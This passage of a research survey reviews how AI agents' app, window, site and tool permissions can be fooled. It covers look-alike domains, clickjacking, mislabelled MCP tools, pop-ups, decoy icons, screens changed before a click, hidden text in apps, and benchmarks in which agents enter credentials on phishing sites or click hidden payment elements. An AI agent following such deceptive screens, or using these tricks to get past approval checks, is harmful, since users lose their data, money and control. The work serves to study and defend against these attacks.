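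Parker argues that web content can't poison the critic directly because the critic never reads it. This seems right, but an indirect route may remain. The critic reads metadata about an action chosen by the planner, which has read the page. If the metadata include text from the page, such as a button's label, an attacker could write part of the critic's input. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, so it is hard to say how serious this is. The critic also has less context than the planner, so it might correctly conclude that buying a ticket fits the task without having enough information to notice that the seller is wrong.

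Chrome adds a few confirmations that don't depend on the critic. It checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks the user before the agent visits one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

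### Approving an app or a window

Claude can also control desktop apps by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The feature is off by default. According to Anthropic, when Claude first needs an app in a session, the user can allow it for that session or deny it. If the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks by message, the approval expires after 30 minutes. A program that takes the name of a previously approved app in a later session should therefore trigger a new prompt.

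The prompt also shows how much control Claude will get. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not control them. In terminals and code editors it can click and scroll but not type, and it gets full control of all other apps. Users can't change these levels. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version, the prompt warns about apps with broad reach. For example, it describes access to a terminal as equivalent to shell access, which is the ability to run commands on the computer.

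Anthropic doesn't state how the software identifies an app or assigns it to a category. Claude gets the most control over apps in the "everything else" category, so on a plain reading of these rules, it would have full control of a browser that the software failed to recognise as one, instead of view-only access. Anthropic's documents also differ on trading platforms. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers the same feature in Claude's workspace for general tasks, lists them as blocked by default.

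Even if the software identifies every app correctly, actions in one app can affect another. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. There is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, so a per-app permission limits where Claude can click but doesn't prevent all effects on other apps.

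OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a longer-lasting approval for Codex. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex can use an app without asking again until the user removes the app from a list. Codex can't automate terminal apps or itself, since this could bypass its security policies, and it can't approve the computer's own security prompts. A user can have an automatic reviewer handle many other requests, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that app approvals still go to the user.

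OpenAI doesn't state which identifier a saved app approval uses, but it does specify the identifiers for administrators' rules. On macOS, these rules use the app's bundle identifier. On Windows, they use the Application User Model ID for packaged apps and the verified publisher and product details for other programs, optionally with the file name. OpenAI warns that for these other programs "a filename alone is not enough".

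The Windows rule for unpackaged programs therefore relies on a signature, while the documented macOS rule relies on a string that another developer could copy. Codex may check more on macOS, but OpenAI's description of the macOS rule doesn't mention the signature or the Team ID.

A bundle identifier can also stay the same when the app changes a lot. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex desktop app into the ChatGPT desktop app and gave the combined app Codex's old identifier, `com.openai.codex`, according to Addigy's guide for Mac administrators, *ChatGPT and Codex Desktop App Merger*. A rule written for Codex under that identifier now also covers ChatGPT. Nobody forged the identifier, and checking the developer's identity wouldn't reveal the change because both apps come from OpenAI.

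OpenWork, a desktop agent, asks the user to approve access to a particular window. According to OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the approval dialog shows the app's name and the requested task, and the user selects a window and one of three scopes: reading the window, operating controls that the app exposes for accessibility, or using the mouse and keyboard while the window is in front. Approval lasts for one session of up to 15 minutes, and OpenWork must ask again to change the app or scope.

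Letting the user point to a window, instead of writing a rule about its name, avoids some of the trouble with window titles. OpenWork must also look again before sending input if the window has moved, changed or stopped matching what it last observed. That addresses the delay between observation and click that Chen and colleagues described. OpenWork doesn't state whether it detects a mismatch by comparing the title, the program that owns the window or the picture on screen. It also doesn't state where the app name in the dialog comes from.

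### Labels that tools give themselves

Tool permissions raise a related problem, since an MCP server writes the hints about its own tools. For tools from connected apps and MCP servers, OpenAI's Codex always requires approval if the hints label a tool as destructive, even if they also label it as read-only.

A program can safely use an untrusted label in this direction. Rank the possible decisions by strictness, with 0 for running the tool, 1 for asking the user and 2 for refusing. Let $b$ be the decision the program would make without the label, and $g(L)$ the minimum strictness that label $L$ calls for. If labels can only tighten the rule, the final decision is

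$$d = \max(b, g(L))$$

and so $d \geq b$ whatever the server writes. A false "destructive" label causes an unnecessary prompt, which is annoying and may make users less attentive to later ones. But no label can get a tool more access than it would have had without one. If a label can lower the decision below $b$, the party that the rule is supposed to restrain can choose its own restriction.

This guarantee does not make the original decision $b$ safe. If a program runs unlabelled tools without asking, a malicious server can leave out the destructive label and its tool will run. The Codex rule helps when an honest developer labels a dangerous tool correctly, or when a careless one gives it contradictory labels.

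The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol write that a read-only hint from an untrusted server "isn't actionable". They also describe a use of hints that would only tighten permissions. If a tool declares that it returns untrusted data, the program could require more approvals for the rest of the session once that tool has run.

Codex also has an approval mode in which a label can loosen the rule. Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026), a post on his blog about Codex, describes this mode, which OpenAI added to the code on July 7, 2026. Codex asks before running a tool if the server labels it destructive or gives it no labels. It runs the tool without asking if the server labels it read-only and not destructive. An unlabelled tool would have $b = 1$, and the server can reduce this to 0 by adding those labels.

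A dishonest server could avoid Codex's approval prompt by labelling a destructive tool only as read-only. Codex gives the destructive label priority when a tool has both labels, which Daniel Vaughan presents as a safeguard, but a dishonest server has no reason to include the destructive label. Codex's optional automatic reviewer wouldn't catch the tool either, because it sees only calls that need approval.

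Whether the new mode makes a user less safe depends on which mode they used before. According to Daniel Vaughan, the older `auto` mode runs unlabelled tools without asking, and the new one asks about them. The new mode also asks again for every call that might write something, with no option to approve a tool for the whole session, so it is stricter overall than `auto`. But a user who was previously asked about every call now depends on servers to label their tools honestly, which is reasonable for a company's own server but much less so for one that a stranger published.

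Suppose an administrator blocks all apps by default and allows `com.example.expenses`. If nothing else checks who made the program, a program can gain access by using that identifier. If the administrator instead allows all apps by default and blocks that identifier, a program can gain access by using a different one. Giving Block priority over Allow resolves conflicts between matching rules, but it doesn't affect a program that matches no rule. Chrome's list of sensitive sites has this limitation too, because a bank missing from the list doesn't trigger the list's confirmation.

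## Studies of people deceived by look-alike names and overlaid pages

Users often grant an AI agent's permission rules based on a name they read in a dialog. Experiments show how often people misread such cues, but most predate AI agents and concern bank websites, webcam prompts and Facebook buttons, so not all of their results apply to agents.

### Look-alike letters in domain names

In April 2000, an anonymous website copied the look of the Bloomberg news service and ran a false story about a takeover of PairGain Technologies at roughly twice its market value. The link contained a numerical address instead of a domain name, but many readers believed the story. PairGain's shares rose 31% and then fell sharply.

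In *The Homograph Attack* (February 2002), Gabrilovich and Gontmakher used this hoax to argue that forgers would soon be able to imitate the domain name as well. Standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets, and several Russian letters look exactly like Latin ones. To show that the attack was feasible, the two researchers registered a version of `microsoft.com` with Russian letters in place of the c and both o's.

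The simplest defence they considered was to ban names that mix alphabets, but they thought this would block useful names such as `CNNenEspañol.com`. A browser could instead highlight suspicious letters, or use a map of identical letters to check whether a requested name looks the same as an existing one.

Chrome now does something close to this. Its address bar shows an international name either in readable form or in the encoded form that starts with `xn--`, and Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the rules for choosing between them. Chrome checks each label separately. If a label mixes Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones, for example, Chrome shows the encoded form.

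The ban on mixing alphabets did not stop look-alike labels written entirely in one alphabet. Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, demonstrated this by buying a domain whose first label resembled "apple" but used only Cyrillic letters. Chrome, Firefox and Opera therefore displayed it in readable form, and in the fonts that Chrome and Firefox used, it was visually indistinguishable from Apple's real domain. Safari was not vulnerable to this attack.

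Zheng reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox on January 20, 2017, and Chrome's developers had a fix in their code by March 24. Firefox's developers decided not to change their browser. They argued that software couldn't detect such names, that their list of trustworthy domain endings had become unworkable as new endings multiplied, and that registries and domain owners should deal with the problem.

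Chrome's fix suggests that software can detect at least some of these names. If every letter in a label belongs to a set of known look-alikes, Chrome shows the encoded form, so Zheng's domain appears as `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`. This rule exempts domain endings where names in the label's alphabet are likely to be genuine, such as `.ru` for Cyrillic.

Another rule uses Unicode's data on confusable characters. The data assign look-alike characters to a common representative, so software can reduce a name $x$ to a "skeleton" $s(x)$. Two different names are confusable if

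$$x \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x) = s(y)$$

Chrome removes accents before making this comparison. If the skeleton matches that of a leading domain, Chrome shows the encoded form.

Chrome also displays a full-page warning if a site's skeleton matches that of a top-500 domain or a site the user has recently engaged with. It skips the warning for sites the user visits fairly often. A small railway outside the top 500 would therefore get this protection only in browsers where the user had recently engaged with its real site. An agent using a fresh browser profile would presumably have no such history.

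Many Chrome users read addresses in other alphabets, and Chromium's developers don't want to make the web harder for them to use. Otherwise, Chrome could avoid most of these complications by always showing the encoded form.

*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) tested such rules with more than 9,000 cases on five major browsers and two mobile ones, in versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. Every browser let some homographs through, and Chrome had reversed some of its rules and allowed certain homographs again. In a user study, the homographs that could get past the browsers were still highly deceptive. Browsers may have closed these gaps since 2020, but Chrome's reversal shows that the rules can also loosen.

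### Whether people read the address

In *Cutting through the Confusion*, Holgers, Watson and Gribble call the domain name a user's "first and most important indication" of who is behind a link, but some users don't look at it.

For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to judge whether websites were genuine. Of the 19 sites, seven were genuine, nine were copies of real phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers had built. Participants knew that some sites would be fake, and they could click around as they normally would. On average they judged 11.6 sites correctly, while coin flips would have averaged 9.5.

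The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage at `bankofthevvest.com`, with two v's in place of the w. Of the 22 participants, 20 judged it genuine. One of them, a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, checked all the browser's indicators and thought the address matched the one he remembered. Of the two participants who rejected the site, only one spotted the double v. The other noticed an outdated date on the page.

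Many participants relied on the page's content, and two mentioned its animated bear. Six clicked on the logo of Verisign, a company that issued web certificates. This opened a genuine Verisign page confirming the certificate of the real bank, whose site was not the one they were judging.

Five participants (23%) judged sites only by their content, never used the address bar, and had the five lowest scores. Because the study had so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 72% to 97% for accepting the fake bank and from about 10% to 43% for ignoring the address bar. The participants had also been warned to expect fakes, so people browsing normally would probably do worse.

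People who read the address can still be deceived if they don't know what it should be. *Deceit and Deception*, a later and larger study, found that addresses such as `www-wellsfargo.com` could get high authenticity ratings when they matched the page's content. Hu and colleagues' more recent user study also examines how people perceive deceptive addresses. Neither study updates the 23% figure for people who never look at the address.

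### What look-alikes do to an agent's permissions

A look-alike of the railway's domain won't match an exact allowlist entry, so the agent will ask the user for approval. The user must then decide whether the site is real, much like the participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study, but unlike them hasn't been told to expect a fake.

If the user chooses to always allow the look-alike site, it gets its own entry on the list. The attack therefore tricks the user into granting permission, while the software still matches sites to the list correctly. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher worried about a similar problem with bookmarks, since someone who bookmarked a forged address might use it for years.

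How names get onto the list therefore matters at least as much as how exactly they are compared. A look-alike has little chance of being approved if an administrator copies the railway's domain from a contract, but it gets a chance on every new errand if a user approves whatever site the agent has just found. An approval dialog could expose Cyrillic letters by showing names in encoded form, but this wouldn't help with `bankofthevvest.com`, which contains only ordinary Latin letters.

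The model may also receive the name before the user sees it, for instance when it chooses a search result. A model that reads the page's text receives different characters for the real name and the look-alike, though it may still miss the difference.

A model that reads a screenshot may not have that information. Let $R(x)$ be the picture that the browser draws of a name $x$. If the font draws two names identically, then for any model $f$

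$$R(x) = R(y) \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(x)) = f(R(y))$$

as long as everything else in the input is the same. Better training can't help the model distinguish identical pictures. If the browser's address bar shows one of the names in encoded form, the pictures differ again, so an agent that relies on screenshots benefits from the browser's display rules in the same way as a person. But the author of a web page can write anything as the visible text of a link, whatever the address bar would show.

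The double v is different because it changes how the name looks as well as its characters, so a model could notice it in a screenshot or in text. Twenty of 22 people missed it, but we can't tell from that whether a model would.

### Clicks that land on something else

Clickjacking can deceive users without a forged name. *Clickjacking Attacks Unresolved*, by Huang and Jackson, credits Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman with first describing it in 2008. In the common version, an attacker's page contains a genuine page in a transparent frame, so a user who tries to click on something visible clicks on the hidden page instead. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this because the attacker's scripts don't need to read or change the hidden page. The user's click triggers the action, and the browser, acting as a confused deputy, carries it out with the user's authority.

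In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. In February 2012 they recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to 27 groups. They used harmless simulations of the attacks and analyzed the results for 2,064 participants. The table shows how many participants clicked on the attacker's target.

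| Attack | Target | Without a defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pointer | Webcam permission | 31 of 72 | 3 of 72, when the screen around the dialog froze |
| Switch during a double-click | Access to a Google account | 43 of 90 | 0 of 88, when the pointer had to leave the dialog and re-enter |
| Fast clicking game with both tricks | Facebook "Like" button | 83 of 84 | 45 of 71, with several defences and a one-second delay |

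In the first attack, the page drew a false pointer some distance from the real one. People who thought they were skipping a video advertisement clicked a button that would have given the site access to their webcam. In a control group without the trick, 4 of 68 people clicked that button. Only about half of the control group tried to skip the advertisement, so Huang and colleagues estimate that the trick worked on 84% of people who tried to skip it.

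In the double-click attack, Google's permission dialog appeared under the pointer between the two clicks, so the second click landed on "Allow". Many of the people who escaped did so only because the dialog loaded slowly. When the dialog ignored clicks for its first quarter of a second, the attack worked on only 2 of 91 people. This delay was nearly as effective as making the pointer re-enter the dialog.

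Google's dialog already had the standard protection against clickjacking, which stops other sites from showing a page in a frame. A site can request this through an instruction called X-Frame-Options, or through a newer one, `frame-ancestors`, which can also list sites that may frame the page. The browser enforces the restriction without asking the user. This stops the common transparent-frame attack, but in the double-click attack the dialog was in its own window, so the protection did not apply.

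Refusing to be framed is also impractical for a Facebook "Like" button, which is meant to appear on other people's sites. Sites also have to opt in to this protection. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) found that only about 15% of the websites it analysed protected themselves against clickjacking, though that figure is too old to indicate how many do so now.

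Huang and colleagues proposed a defence for pages that need to be framed. When a user clicks a sensitive button, the browser compares a screenshot of the button with a picture of the button drawn on its own, and cancels the click if they differ. The prototype added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click. The web standards body W3C later drafted protections based on this design, but *Clickjacking Revisited* presents five attacks on human perception that completely bypassed those protections, with success rates from 20% to 99%.

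Some of these defences suit people better than agents. A short delay works because people need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. An agent may choose where to click from a screenshot that is several seconds old, so the delay could end before the agent clicks on a dialog it has never seen. Checking the screen again just before the click addresses this more directly, and OpenWork says its agent does this if a window has changed.

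The false pointer, however, may be less effective against an agent that sends coordinates instead of steering by the pointer it sees. The success rates in the table are for people and shouldn't be used as estimates for agents, which may be deceived more or less often.

### Hidden screens on Android and in browser extensions

Two studies from 2025 found new ways to hide what a user is clicking on. In one of them, *TapTrap*, Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which an Android app with no permissions opens another screen and uses the transition animation to keep it invisible. TU Wien Informatics, the researchers' department, describes a demonstration in which players think they are tapping bugs in a game but are operating a browser they can't see.

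With TapTrap, an app can get access to sensitive data without the user realising they have granted it. Even a permission dialog that names the right app can fail, because the user never sees the name. Android's existing defences were designed to detect overlays, but TapTrap used animations, so it got past them even on Android 15.

Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable to the attack, but found no evidence that any app was using it. In a study, all 20 participants missed at least one variant. The problem also affected web pages that apps open in a browser. Firefox 136 fixed its version of the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-1939 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database.

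Marek Tóth found a related weakness in password managers that run as browser extensions. SecurityWeek reported that all 11 he tested, which had nearly 40 million active installations in total, were vulnerable. These extensions draw their menus inside the web page, where the page's scripts can make a menu invisible while it still responds to clicks. A user who thinks they are dismissing a cookie banner may instead tell the extension to fill in their personal details.

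*Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks*, a notice from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, concludes that no single party can eliminate the problem. Websites, extension developers and users each control part of it. The same weakness could affect an agent that shows its approval dialog inside a web page. A dialog drawn by the browser is harder for the page to hide.

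### Platform fixes compared with careful users

These studies somewhat support the claim that changing the platform works better than asking people to be careful. Participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study were trying to spot fakes and still got about 40% of the sites wrong. Chrome's change protected its users from Zheng's domain even if they knew nothing about Cyrillic letters. But none of these studies compared a platform fix with security training. Dhamija and colleagues explained domain names to their participants only after the test, so their study shows the limits of a warning but didn't test training.

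People who become more suspicious of every site might reject more fakes but also more genuine sites. In the same study, 77% of participants rejected a genuine page of the broker E\*Trade, which had a plain design and was on another company's domain. Similarly, if a railway sells tickets through a contractor's domain, a careful user who has to approve that domain might refuse.

Password managers show how a platform fix can limit the damage even after a user makes a mistake. 1Password, one of the companies affected by Tóth's findings, says its extension fills in logins only on the websites saved with them. A malicious site can trick the user into clicking the hidden menu, but it can't get the password for another site this way. Names and addresses have no such restriction, because users want to fill them in anywhere, so such a site can steal them with the same trick.

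Chromium's developers write that password managers fill a password only on the exact domain it belongs to, but 1Password's default is looser. A login saved for `auth.example.com` can also appear on `support.example.com` unless the user turns on exact matching. An attacker who had taken over the support site could therefore benefit from the hidden menu.

1Password found no complete technical fix for the clickjacking. It already asked users to confirm before it filled in credit card details, using a browser-drawn alert that the page couldn't hide. In August 2025 it let users turn on similar alerts for other kinds of data. These alerts prevent silent theft, but they leave the decision to the user, who may not read them.

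Older studies suggest that many people won't pay attention to warnings. When Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 participants a warning about a certificate, 15 immediately clicked "OK" without reading it. They also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people whose toolbars warned of suspicious sites still gave away information 34% of the time. Both warnings were platform changes, but they depended on people paying attention, so it would be misleading to count them as evidence for platform fixes that don't require attention.

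Huang and colleagues found a further limit in their clicking game, where 45 of 71 participants eventually clicked on the "Like" button despite the strongest defences. Many did so after moving the pointer around it for several seconds. The defences did reduce the number of people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button, from 78 of 84 participants to 1 of 71. These people had probably not noticed what the button was.

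In a version of the game without clickjacking, 83 of 84 people clicked the "Like" button. The game had accustomed them to clicking one button after another, and this looked like the next one. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a webcam permission button, 69 of 71 people clicked that too. A browser can keep a permission button visible, but it can't make the user consider what the button does. An agent that asks for approval many times during a task could create a similar habit, although its requests would come much more slowly than the buttons in the game.

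## Experiments on agents shown deceptive screens and look-alike sites

Researchers have tested how AI agents handle deceptive screens since at least 2024. Most experiments measure whether an agent clicks the wrong thing or sends data to the wrong site. Few change only a name, so it is often unclear whether a false identifier caused the mistake. The experiments also differ widely in what the attacker controls, from the text of one pop-up to a program running on the user's computer.

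### Pop-ups and a disguised button

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inserted pop-ups into 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 web tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. They tested five models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents saw only a screenshot, while others also received accessibility text and a number on each clickable element. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. These models are long out of date, so the rate doesn't show how often current agents would click.

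The attacker in this test knew the user's request, which someone buying advertising space rarely would. Each pop-up summarised that request, told the agent where to click and carried an "OK" label. When the summary was only a guess based on what was on the screen, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo working from desktop screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on the web tasks. Agents almost never clicked blank pop-ups, so the text mattered much more than the obstruction.

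Labelling the pop-up's button "ADVERTISEMENT" instead of "OK" helped only a little, and GPT-4 Turbo still clicked in 66.5% of steps. Telling the same agent to ignore pop-ups made no real difference (it clicked in 95.9% of steps), while a longer warning that also covered on-screen instructions to click reduced the rate to 52.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then repeated the warning at every step, the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, and a small change to the pop-up's wording raised this to 44%.

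In one successful attack, the agent wrote that it would click the correct field on an airline's page, but it sent the pop-up's coordinates instead. A reviewer that read only the stated plan would have approved the click.

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page's only visible button lined up exactly with a hidden element from another site, and clicking there triggered a simulated payment under the user's login. Operator clicked it without asking for confirmation. This case study has no trial count, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The researchers reported it to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

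Jones and colleagues blame what they call weak interface-action binding. The agent chose the button by its appearance, and nothing checked that the click would perform the labeled action. They recommend comparing the visible control with the page's underlying code at the moment of the click, and making the user sign in again before a payment.

They also attribute the failure to the delay between looking and clicking, which seems less convincing. As they describe the page, the hidden element was there from the start, so a second screenshot would have shown the same harmless button. But the element that received the click belonged to a different origin from the blog. Under a rule that allows clicks on the blog's site, software that checked only the address bar would have allowed the click, while software that checked the element's origin could have refused it.

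### Decoy icons

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted ordinary icons from real interfaces onto screenshots and checked whether a model still clicked the right place. The icons contained no instructions or harmful content, so a filter looking for malicious text would find nothing. The researchers also excluded icons that overlapped the correct target too much or looked nearly identical to it.

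The tests covered 19 models from eight families and 885 screenshots on which two specialist models had originally clicked correctly. For each screenshot, a language model proposed icons and positions, the program tried them on a target model, and the next round started from the most promising version. Against the most robust models, this search succeeded 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as placing icons at random. Icons optimised against two different models worked almost equally well on the others, differing by about one percentage point.

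An attack here usually counted as a success if the click missed the correct target, wherever it landed. Yang and colleagues also counted clicks on the added icons, which matter more to an attacker who wants a particular button pressed. After a first success, models clicked an added icon in just over 15% of further trials, compared with under 1% for random icons. Distracting a model was therefore much easier than steering it reliably.

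The attacker in this experiment knew the instruction and the position of the correct target, and could edit the screenshot. A website owner controls their own page but would have to guess the instruction. The experiment also ended at the predicted click, so it did not test whether a permission policy would block that click.

### Screens that change before the click

Chen and colleagues warned that a window can change while an agent is working. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured how long an attacker has to make such a change. On ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the delay between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.

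Security researchers call this kind of flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Let $E(c,t)$ be the element that would receive a click at position $c$ at time $t$. The attack succeeds if

$$E(c, T_{\text{obs}}) = e^* \quad\text{and}\quad E(c, T_{\text{act}}) = e_A \neq e^*$$

where $e^*$ is the element the agent meant to click, $e_A$ belongs to the attacker, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ and $T_{\text{act}}$ are the times of the screenshot and the click. The model can read the screenshot perfectly and still click the wrong element.

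Xu assumed that the attacker could run a program in the user's desktop session but couldn't alter the agent or its connection to the model. In each trial, something changed one second after the screenshot. The table shows how often the click went to the attacker. Each figure is based on 45 trials with no defence.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
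| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A small window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The researcher had positioned the small window for Claude's clicks, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, so Qwen's 0% doesn't mean that it noticed the window. The 100% figures show that the mechanism works, but they don't predict how often it would work across ordinary software, because the last two attacks used variations of a single checkout page. Two less intrusive versions of the first attack, a corner banner and a warning dialog, redirected none of Claude's clicks in 90 trials.

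Xu's defence checks the screen again immediately before the click, comparing the pixels around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It blocked the two window attacks on Claude in all 180 trials, with no false alarms and a delay of less than a tenth of a second.

The same defence stopped almost nothing against the invisible layer, because the layer changed neither the picture of the screen nor the list of windows. Checking the site's name would presumably have failed too, since the page's address stayed the same. Xu suggests monitoring the page's internal structure as well as the screen.

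These results are less worrying if the attacker could have done the same harm without the agent. A malicious program in the user's session can often read the user's files and may be able to send its own clicks. But such a program can also use the agent to make a harmful click look like part of a task the user requested.

### Apps that look different to the agent

On a phone, the attacker can be the app's publisher. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, altered 13 open-source Android apps so that agents would read misleading text that users were unlikely to see. They put some of it in accessibility descriptions. For agents that use screenshots, they placed content behind the camera cutout, where a screenshot can still capture it, or wrote text in a colour very close to the background.

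The text steered agents towards a harmless decoy button. The researchers optimised it on a separate set of sample tasks, and the attacker finalised it before release without knowing what users would later ask for. The study used 546 tasks, five agent programs and three models: GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-Flash and the small Gemma 4 E4B IT. When the researchers edited only the text or image given to the model, the agent chose the decoy as its first action in 77.4% of cases on average. In working apps, it clicked the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of cases.

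The most effective single strategy was to misrepresent the state of the app, for instance by claiming that a feature was locked. With Qwen3.5-Flash, this worked in 42.3% of cases before optimisation, compared with 21.4% for false shortcuts and 11.7% for false recommendations. The agents seem to have been more likely to press a button when it was presented as necessary than when it was presented as a good choice.

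Li and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four reasoning levels on tasks that the apps supported. False text misled the model more often at the highest level (79.1%) than at the lowest (43.3%). They suggest that a model that thinks for longer may keep returning to the false text as evidence. They tested only one model in one agent program, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

A person supervising the agent would probably not have seen the faint text that caused its behaviour. Of 186 people who examined a screenshot, none noticed it before the researchers told them where to look, and 37.1% still couldn't see it afterwards. Nine others used an altered app on their own phones and also missed it. Li and colleagues propose warning the model, training it on such attacks, or blurring screenshots slightly to remove faint text, but didn't test these defences.

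None of this required a false app name. If a user approves a note-taking app and its publisher has hidden misleading text in it, the package name and signature will still be correct. Verifying the app's identity would at least show whose key signed it, and could expose someone who had repackaged another developer's app.

### Deceptive interfaces in a wider set of attacks

Most of these studies test one trick at a time. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to generate many kinds of attack on agents like OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills between sessions. One of its 12 attack strategies, "UI Redressing / Visual Ambiguity", covers misleading labels, look-alike interfaces, overlays, dialogs and confusion about which window is active, so a successful attack in this category may not have relied on a false name.

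The researchers tested the two stages of the attacks separately. In the first, an outsider used a web page, file or message to get a malicious instruction into the agent's saved files. In the second, the instruction was already saved, and the researchers tested whether the agent acted on it. Deceptive interfaces were particularly effective at the first stage on OpenClaw and two similar agents, and much less effective at the second, perhaps because a misleading screen can lead an agent to save an instruction but has less effect once the instruction is in the agent's own files.

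Li and colleagues' overall success rates combine all attack strategies, so they can't be used as a rate for deceptive interfaces. The researchers ran OpenClaw with four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, attacks succeeded in 65.7% of cases at the first stage and 69.2% at the second, with 150 cases per model at each stage. These cases also included only attacks that had already worked in a trial run, by default with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenClaw. After the researchers had generated 1,500 samples, 20.1% of first-stage attacks and 46.1% of second-stage attacks had qualified.

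SeClaw, an agent program designed for security, reduced the success rates to 13.0% and 10.5%. It also completed fewer legitimate tasks, with 52.8% completed at the first stage compared with 78.5% for OpenClaw.

Saved files matter for name-based permissions because they may include an allowlist. One harm the researchers define is an agent adding an attacker's source to a lasting allowlist. The attacker then doesn't need to imitate an approved name, because their own name is on the list.

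### Look-alike domains

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled test of names. It gave seven models synthetic passwords and personal data for 15 fictional services, then asked them to sign in at an address the user supplied. Half of the 512 scenarios led to a phishing site. Each of these had a legitimate counterpart with the same service, style of request and safety guidance, but the genuine address.

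The fake sites used eight warning signs, most of which appeared only in the URL. The table shows how often each model submitted data for five of these signs, with 32 scenarios for each.

| Model | One-character misspelling | Look-alike character | Wrong domain ending | Service's name under another domain | Right host, no encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.2% | 0% | 34.4% | 9.4% | 87.5% |
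| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.8% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 28.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.5% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Some models can therefore notice a small change in a name. But they received the URL as text, so Claude Sonnet 5's 0% may not hold for agents that rely on screenshots, where the two letters may look identical.

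The wrong domain endings were harder for the best models, perhaps because the services were fictional. If a credit union doesn't appear in a model's training data, the model has no basis for judging which suffix is correct. It might do better with a famous bank, whose real domain is probably in that data. If the railway in the train-ticket errand is small, it could be closer to the fictional credit union.

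In half of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the model some way to find out the official domain, so the table mixes informed and uninformed guesses. Their comparison of different kinds of guidance separates these better:

| Model | No guidance | Official domain and an instruction to compare | Tool that checks the URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
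| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.9% | 71.9% | 62.5% |

The results for the two Claude models are close to what one would expect if they rejected every false name but accepted every unencrypted page. Each kind of guidance had 64 phishing scenarios, spread over eight warning signs, so there were about eight unencrypted pages in each group and

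$$\frac{8}{64} = 12.5\%$$

Ahmed and colleagues confirm the general pattern. When the agents checked an address, they compared the host but ignored the missing encryption. A permission tied only to a host also fails to check for encryption.

It is debatable whether submitting a password there should count as phishing. The host is correct and the genuine service might receive the password, but without a certificate the agent has no evidence of that. Excluding these scenarios lowers the overall rate from 19.9% to about 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 31.2% to about 23% for Claude Opus 4.8.

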